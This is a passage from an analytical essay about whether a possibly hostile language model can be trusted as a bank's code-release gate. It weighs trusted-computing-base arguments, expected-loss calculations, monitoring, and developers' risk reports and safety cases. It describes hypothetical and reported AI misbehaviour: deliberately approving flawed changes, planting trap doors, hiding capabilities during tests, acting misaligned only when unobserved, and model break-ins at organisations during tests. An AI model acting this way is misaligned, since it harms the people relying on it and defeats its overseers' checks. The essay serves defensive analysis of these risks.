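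The designs that exclude the model don't solve this problem. Suppose an engineer submits change 4127 to a gate that uses PerMIT. Because the engineer typed the number, the agent may pass it to the release tool, and Action Integrity doesn't cover whether it should do so. In Bounded Agents, releasing reviewed changes would be the declared task, so the gateway would allow the release.

Composable Trust is stricter. The model's verdict depends on the submitted code, so the verdict has the code's low rank and can't authorise a release. To get any changes released, the bank would have to raise the rank of the model's approvals, which would mean relying on the model's judgement again.

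Muruaga's advice to limit authority works well for an agent with more permissions than its job needs, but the gate has only one important permission, and it needs that permission to do its job. If approval depends on the model's judgement, the model is in the TCB, even if the bank's diagram shows it outside.

### Answers that are cheap to check

The bank can avoid relying on the model if it has an easy way to check the answers. Shkolnikov notes that an ordinary program can make a guarantee exact where there is a precise specification to check against. Suppose a customer makes one payment to cover some of 40 unpaid invoices and doesn't say which. There are 2^40 possible combinations, or about a trillion. If a model proposes one, a program can add up the invoices and compare the total with the payment, and a wrong total will fail whatever the model's goals are. Formal proofs have the same advantage,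 because once Lean has checked a proof, nobody needs to trust whoever wrote it.

Such a check shows only that the proposed combination adds up to the right amount. If two combinations do, a hostile model can choose whichever suits it. It could also claim that no combination matches, and a single addition can't show whether that is true. Jiang and colleagues warn that Lean certifies their theorems but doesn't show that a deployed system matches them.

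Approving a code change means asserting that it contains no way for money to leave an account without proper authority. The bank can usually check this only by reviewing the change again with the same care. A refusal can be much easier to check. If the model reports a flaw, the bank can ask for a transaction that exploits it, run the transaction on a test system and see whether the money moves. The bank can therefore easily check many of the model's refusals, but not its approvals, which are the decisions that let harmful changes through.

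For a few properties, the bank could make approvals easy to check too. It might require each change to come with a formal proof that every transfer still passes through the two-signature check. A small program could verify the proof, no matter who or what wrote it. But this works only for rules the bank can state exactly, and a change can obey all of them and still be harmful.

Otherwise, checking an approval requires a second judgement from a person or another model, which then also belongs to the TCB. When Jiang and colleagues used small Qwen models to decide what PerMIT should allow, they observed no successful attacks, but they have not tested these verifiers against attackers who keep adjusting the text until it gets through. The verifiers also refused some harmless requests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the main usefulness score was 96 with perfect decisions, but 80 with one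 Qwen model and 77 with the other. A second model also may not be independent of the first.

The bank could instead have a human reviewer approve each change first, and then allow the model only to raise objections, each with a transaction that demonstrates the flaw. If the model didn't object to a harmful change, the bank would be no worse off than with the human reviewer alone. If it raised false objections, the test system would expose them, though this would take some time. The model would therefore be outside the TCB for the policy on unauthorised payments, as long as the reviewers didn't become careless because they expected it to catch their mistakes. However, the bank probably wanted a model as its gate mainly to reduce the number of human reviews, and this arrangement would not do that.

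## Does the possibility of misaligned goals alone disqualify a model?

The bank can't prove that its release gate has no harmful goals, and a hostile gate could cost it 100 million dollars in a year. There are two arguments that the bank should therefore keep the model out, and only one of them is based partly on how likely the harm is.

### The argument from possibility

1. If a component in the TCB fails, the security policy can break.
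2. A component that might have hostile goals might fail deliberately, when its failure would do the most harm.
3. No component that might fail deliberately belongs in the TCB.
4. The model might have hostile goals.

Therefore, the model does not belong in the TCB.

The first premise only restates what a TCB is, and the evidence so far makes the second and fourth hard to deny. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, that any possibility of deliberate failure disqualifies a component, no matter how small the possibility or how little the component could do.

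If the possibility of misaligned goals were enough to disqualify a model, it would disqualify people too. Robert Hanssen passed the FBI's vetting and went on to spy for Moscow, and any reviewer at a bank might be taking bribes. Adding a second reviewer to watch the first wouldn't rule out bribery, because the second might be taking bribes too.

The short rule-checking program has no goals, but it runs on components that someone may have subverted. Its compiler could contain a trap door like Thompson's, and the maker of the processor could have altered the chip. A defender of the argument might limit the third premise to components with goals of their own. This would exempt compilers and chips but not human reviewers, and it is hard to see why the bank should care about the distinction, since it loses the same money whether the gate approved a bad change to pursue its own goals or because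 a programmer subverted it years earlier.

If a bank applied the premise consistently, nobody and nothing could approve its software. It would have to either release changes without review or stop releasing them, even those that fix security flaws. The argument rules out too much, so its third premise must be wrong.

The defender could reply that the bank has to rely on processors and people but can do without a language model, so it has no reason to add another risk. This reply works if the model would be an extra component with the power to approve changes alone. But if the model replaces human reviewers, one possibly hostile component takes the place of others, and the premise excludes both the reviewers and the model. If the defender says that human reviewers are less likely to be hostile or can do less damage, the argument no longer rests on possibility alone.

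### The argument from risk

1. A component belongs in a particular position in the TCB only if someone can show that its chance of being hostile is low enough for the harm it could do there.
2. A hostile model in the gate's position could do very great harm.
3. Nobody can show that the model's chance of being hostile is low enough for harm of that size.

Therefore, the model does not belong in that position.

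The third premise is well supported, because tests can't catch a hostile gate that passes them all, and nobody knows how common such gates are.

Someone could object that this argument also excludes people and compilers, since nobody has measured the chance that a given reviewer is corrupt or that a given compiler contains a trap door. The usual reply is that there is independent evidence about these components or that their reach is limited. Both are true of a human reviewer to some extent. Banks have long experience of fraud by employees, and a corrupt reviewer can approve only the changes sent to them at one bank.

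A compiler affects a great many programs, so trusting one requires better evidence. Engineers can get some through diverse double-compiling. They build the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the resulting program to build the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its builds are repeatable, the final program should match it bit for bit. A self-copying trap door like Thompson's would show up as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contained a matching one. Nothing comparable exists for a language model. Two training runs that start from different random numbers produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with either, so a difference between them would not be a warning sign.

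The reply works less well for other components. The bank can't rebuild its processors from a second source, and millions of people using the same chip is weak evidence that it has no trap door waiting for a secret trigger. The argument from risk does count against components like XZ Utils, which had very wide reach and little independent checking, and that seems right. Few engineers would have chosen to make login security depend on a compression tool. Engineers who accept the argument can usually remove the dependency or look for better evidence, so they still have something to build on.

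The bank could also change the gate's position so that a hostile gate could do little harm. The second premise would then be false, and the conclusion would not follow. The argument therefore excludes a model from particular positions, depending on what it could do in them.

### Trust for one property and one authority

The claim that the bank trusts a component is incomplete unless it specifies what the bank trusts the component to do. The bank might rely on it to protect one property, such as secrecy, integrity or availability. The bank also gives the component some authority, meaning the actions that the system will carry out on the component's decision alone.

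Suppose the bank uses a model to restart payment servers when they stop responding. The model receives readings of how busy each server is and can only issue restart commands. If it were hostile, it could shut down payments on the day most customers receive their wages, which would be expensive. But it couldn't reveal anyone's account details, because it never receives them. The bank could reasonably trust this model to keep payments running while refusing to trust it with secrets.

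Shumailov and colleagues defend a similarly narrow kind of trust in their proposal to use models as neutral parties. They argue that running one agreed model with a fixed prompt and limited outputs requires less trust than letting a machine run arbitrary code. They also want monitoring tools that can stop the model if they detect an attack. But they concede that the privacy and correctness of their approach depend on heuristic assumptions about the model, while cryptography can rely on mathematical ones.

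Whether a model should be disqualified depends as much on what it has the authority to do as on whether it might have misaligned goals. It is safer to let a model refuse changes than approve them, because the bank can check many of the gate's refusals more easily than its approvals. A hostile gate could still refuse the repair for a flaw that criminals were already exploiting. The bank could let two managers together overrule a refusal, so that a bad refusal would cause only some delay. Letting managers overrule approvals would help much less, because nothing would alert them to the bad ones.

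The same model can also do well on tests of one property and poorly on tests of another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best score so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests alignment across thousands of simulated scenarios. It was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it had been given or to take actions that are hard to reverse. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that in tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model compared. A bank choosing a model to review its own engineers' work might care most about the audit, while the refusal rate would matter more for an assistant that strangers can use.

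### When the savings are worth the risk

If the model's possible hostility doesn't rule it out automatically, the bank has to weigh that risk against the benefits. Suppose the model saves 3 million dollars a year compared with human review and makes the same number of ordinary errors. If it is hostile, it costs the bank 100 million dollars a year. Let S be the saving, L the loss from a hostile gate, and p the chance that the gate is hostile. The bank's expected gain from using the model is

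S − pL,

which is positive as long as p is below S/L, or 3 percent. At a 1 percent chance of hostility, the bank expects to gain 2 million dollars a year. At 5 percent, it expects to lose 2 million.

| Loss from a hostile gate | Chance of hostility at which the saving is cancelled out |
|---|---|
| 10 million dollars | 30% |
| 100 million dollars | 3% |
| 1 billion dollars | 0.3% |
| 10 billion dollars | 0.03% |

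The comparison so far assumes that human reviewers are never dishonest. Let h be the chance that one of the reviewers is corrupt, and D the loss that reviewer would cause. The model is then worth using if pL is less than S + hD. If h is 1 percent and a corrupt reviewer sees one of the ten critical changes a year, D is 10 million dollars and hD is 100,000 dollars. The break-even value of p rises only from 3 to 3.1 percent. If a corrupt reviewer could do as much damage as a hostile gate, it would rise to 4 percent.

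Comparing the model with people is fair because the bank has to use some kind of reviewer, and no reviewer is perfect. But the comparison supports using the model less than it may seem to, because even if people and models were equally likely to be hostile, a model that reads every change could do ten times as much damage as a person who reads a tenth of them.

### When the calculation fails

The calculation depends on the size of the loss, and some losses have no obvious limit. Suppose a hostile gate would cost the bank 100 million dollars with probability 1/2, 200 million with probability 1/4, 400 million with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 50 million dollars to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. Any nonzero chance of hostility would then outweigh the 3 million dollars saved. In this special case, the argument from risk leads to the same conclusion as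 the argument from possibility.

A real bank can't lose more than it has. If it is worth 30 billion dollars and could lose all of it, the break-even chance is 0.01 percent. Even that is too high, because a collapsed bank can't make up the loss with later years' savings, and the calculation leaves out its customers' losses. It also ignores the effect of many banks choosing the same model. Three hundred banks like this one would together save 900 million dollars a year and, if the model were hostile, lose 30 billion. The break-even chance is still 3 percent, but all the losses would come at once, and no single bank has a reason to count the others' losses.

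The calculation also fails if nobody can defend a figure for p. Suppose one specialist thinks the chance of hostility is 0.1 percent and another thinks it is 10 percent, and neither can show that the other is wrong. The bank would expect to gain 2.9 million dollars on the lower estimate and lose 7 million on the higher one. An average of the two would have no more evidence behind it than the estimates had. A manager who wants the savings could settle on 2 percent, and nobody could prove that figure wrong.

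The bank may be able to avoid the problem by limiting the possible loss, which is easier to check than the model's goals. If 10 percent is the highest defensible estimate of p, the model is worth using as long as a hostile gate can't cost the bank more than 30 million dollars. The bank might stay under that limit by keeping human review for the ten critical changes and letting the model decide the rest. If a hostile gate then approved 100 harmful ordinary changes before anyone noticed, at 10,000 dollars each, the bank would lose 1 million dollars. That is less than the 3 million saved, so p would no longer affect the decision.

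This depends on recognising critical changes without the model's help. A short program could send a human any change to a protected file, but a change elsewhere might be just as dangerous. If the program missed one critical change each year and the gate wrongly approved it, the loss would be 11 million dollars and the break-even chance about 27 percent, which still leaves more room for error than 3 percent.

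### A fixed rule or continuous evaluation

Shkolnikov avoids estimating p because Composable Trust never relies on the model for decisions about authority. That choice doesn't depend on treating any possibility of hostility as disqualifying. Shkolnikov compares the design with human organisations, which get dependable work from unreliable people partly because employees follow an order based on its source in the chain of command, so a stray note has no authority even if it is worded like an order. Similarly, a model can do useful work without having authority over what the system does.

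Shkolnikov also objects to relying on a model to enforce a list of prohibitions on itself, because that makes an untrusted component its own reference monitor. This is a good reason to exclude a model wherever a fixed program can make the decision. A fixed rule excluding models is also harder to bend than a calculation when someone wants to save money. But the rule doesn't help the bank decide how to review code when no fixed program can do the job, and excluding the model then means relying on people, whose goals are also uncertain.

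Pistillo and colleagues would admit models to sensitive positions but keep checking them. They want the US government to treat a model's reliability as "a continuously validated operational condition", in addition to any judgement made when an agency buys it. If a model showed a behaviour that the agency had listed as disqualifying, the agency would contain it, revoke its authority and carry out a formal review. Continuous evaluation makes sense for a component that its supplier keeps updating, and it doesn't require anyone to establish first whether the model has harmful goals.

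In the bank's calculation, however, monitoring mostly reduces L. It lowers p only if a hostile gate is detected before it does serious harm. If the bank reliably stopped a hostile gate after its first bad approval of a critical change, the loss would fall from 100 million dollars to 10 million and the break-even chance would rise to 30 percent. But someone has to notice that approval, and a change that creates a hidden flaw may do no visible harm for months. Monitoring is therefore a good reason to admit a model where mistakes show up quickly, but less so where they stay hidden.

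### What Anthropic means by "low" risk

Model developers don't treat the possibility of misaligned goals as disqualifying either. Anthropic, for example, publishes assessments of the risk and releases models anyway. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic reached almost the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated a "very low" rating for an earlier model, Fable 5, and reported no new worrying signs in Opus 5.

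By September the rating had worsened. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, it described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and referred readers to its August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons. That report concentrates on two other models, Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, and covers events only up to 15 July. The rating for Opus 5.5 therefore depends partly on its similarity to those two models.

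The bank can't take "low" to mean that p is below 3 percent. Anthropic doesn't attach that number to the word, and it is rating the risk of catastrophe, which is much narrower than the chance that a model has a harmful goal. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered, including sabotage of safety research, escape from the company's control and interference in government decisions. The route most similar to the release gate is planting trap doors in code to help future misaligned models. A gate that cost one bank 100 million dollars would probably not count as a catastrophe in this sense.

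The structure of Anthropic's argument is still useful to the bank. The company treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as the product of its probability, the harm expected if it occurs, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. If the bank's gate had a 3 percent chance of being hostile and safeguards prevented two thirds of a $100 million loss, the expected loss would be $1 million. Thezvi calls this formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but it is useful only to someone with defensible values for the inputs.

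Anthropic supports its values with eight main claims. The first and most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to plan and carry out harm without leaving signs for Anthropic to find. The evidence is that models did poorly in tests of skills such as reasoning without writing the reasoning down. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model might hide its abilities in these tests, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report.

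Other claims distinguish pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. Anthropic considers undetected severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". Its reasons include its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training misaligned ones, and the results of its alignment tests. A gate that fails only on changes that would weaken its own record would be an example of context-dependent misalignment, about which Anthropic is less confident. Thezvi finds the arguments about this kind weak because they rest mostly on the company's experience so far. He adds that a model could be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

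Anthropic also claims that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. Part of the reasoning is that a model would have to try many times to cause such harm, and monitoring would catch at least one attempt. Thezvi points out that Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins at three organisations only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old records. This is a fair objection, although the break-ins happened during tests, and the claim is mainly about Anthropic staff's everyday work with models.

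Despite these criticisms, thezvi agrees with the overall rating. He explains that Anthropic's separate claims would have supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. The change therefore seems to reflect doubt about the evidence more than the discovery of a new danger.

The misalignment argument received stronger outside checking in 2025 than in August 2026. METR independently reviewed the 2025 pilot report, and Anthropic (2025) let it read the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. For the August 2026 report, thezvi writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an external review but had not. The report includes a review by Claude, and thezvi says it raised one of his concerns, that a company that knows what it will measure may end up training its models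 to do well on those measurements. But a model from the family under assessment can't provide an independent check, for the same reason that a second copy of the gate adds little protection.

METR and Frontier Design, both outside evaluators, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. In the system card's summary, Anthropic says external testing supported its conclusion about how well the model can do AI research, but does not say the same about the misalignment rating.

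### OpenAI and safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI asked what a developer should have to show before it continues training a model. Its proposal borrows the idea of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. An earlier paper on applying them to advanced models, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk.

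Like the argument from risk, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to give positive reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The developer can't go ahead just because nobody has shown that the model is hostile. A safety case also applies only to a given context, so a convincing case for a model that restarts servers would not be a case for letting the same model approve payment software.

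OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which they reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

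The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the evidence OpenAI wants in such a case. Developers would check training tasks for ways to cheat and avoid rewarding models that found them. They would measure how often a model recognises a test, and set levels at which training must stop. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, so that training wouldn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. Developers would also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and attack their own isolated test environments to find gaps. Several of these measures directly address what went wrong in the Hugging Face attack.

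According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology site, several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. A veto is better protection than a majority vote, since one worried manager is enough to stop a run. But everyone who holds a veto works for the company that wants the model, so they may share reasons to be optimistic.

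OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of behaviour it had observed, while GPT-6 Astra, which might also have had hidden goals, stayed on sale. On the day news of the shelving broke, OpenAI published its September guidelines, which cover only training with reinforcement learning and not deployment inside or outside the company. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on thezvi, says the guidelines' measures might not be enough but that carrying them all out would be a great improvement.

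By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases and had described its approach to deployment. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that during research it relies heavily on isolating its models because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It trains frontier models without live internet access and tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to break out. As models gain wider access in deployment, their alignment and the controls around them become more important. A customer like the bank therefore uses the model when OpenAI depends more on alignment, the hardest of its protections to verify. An internal safety group may review OpenAI's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

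OpenAI's leaders later proposed extending the burden of proof to the whole industry. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They left open how anyone would enforce this. OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help set the levels. It published its own models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.
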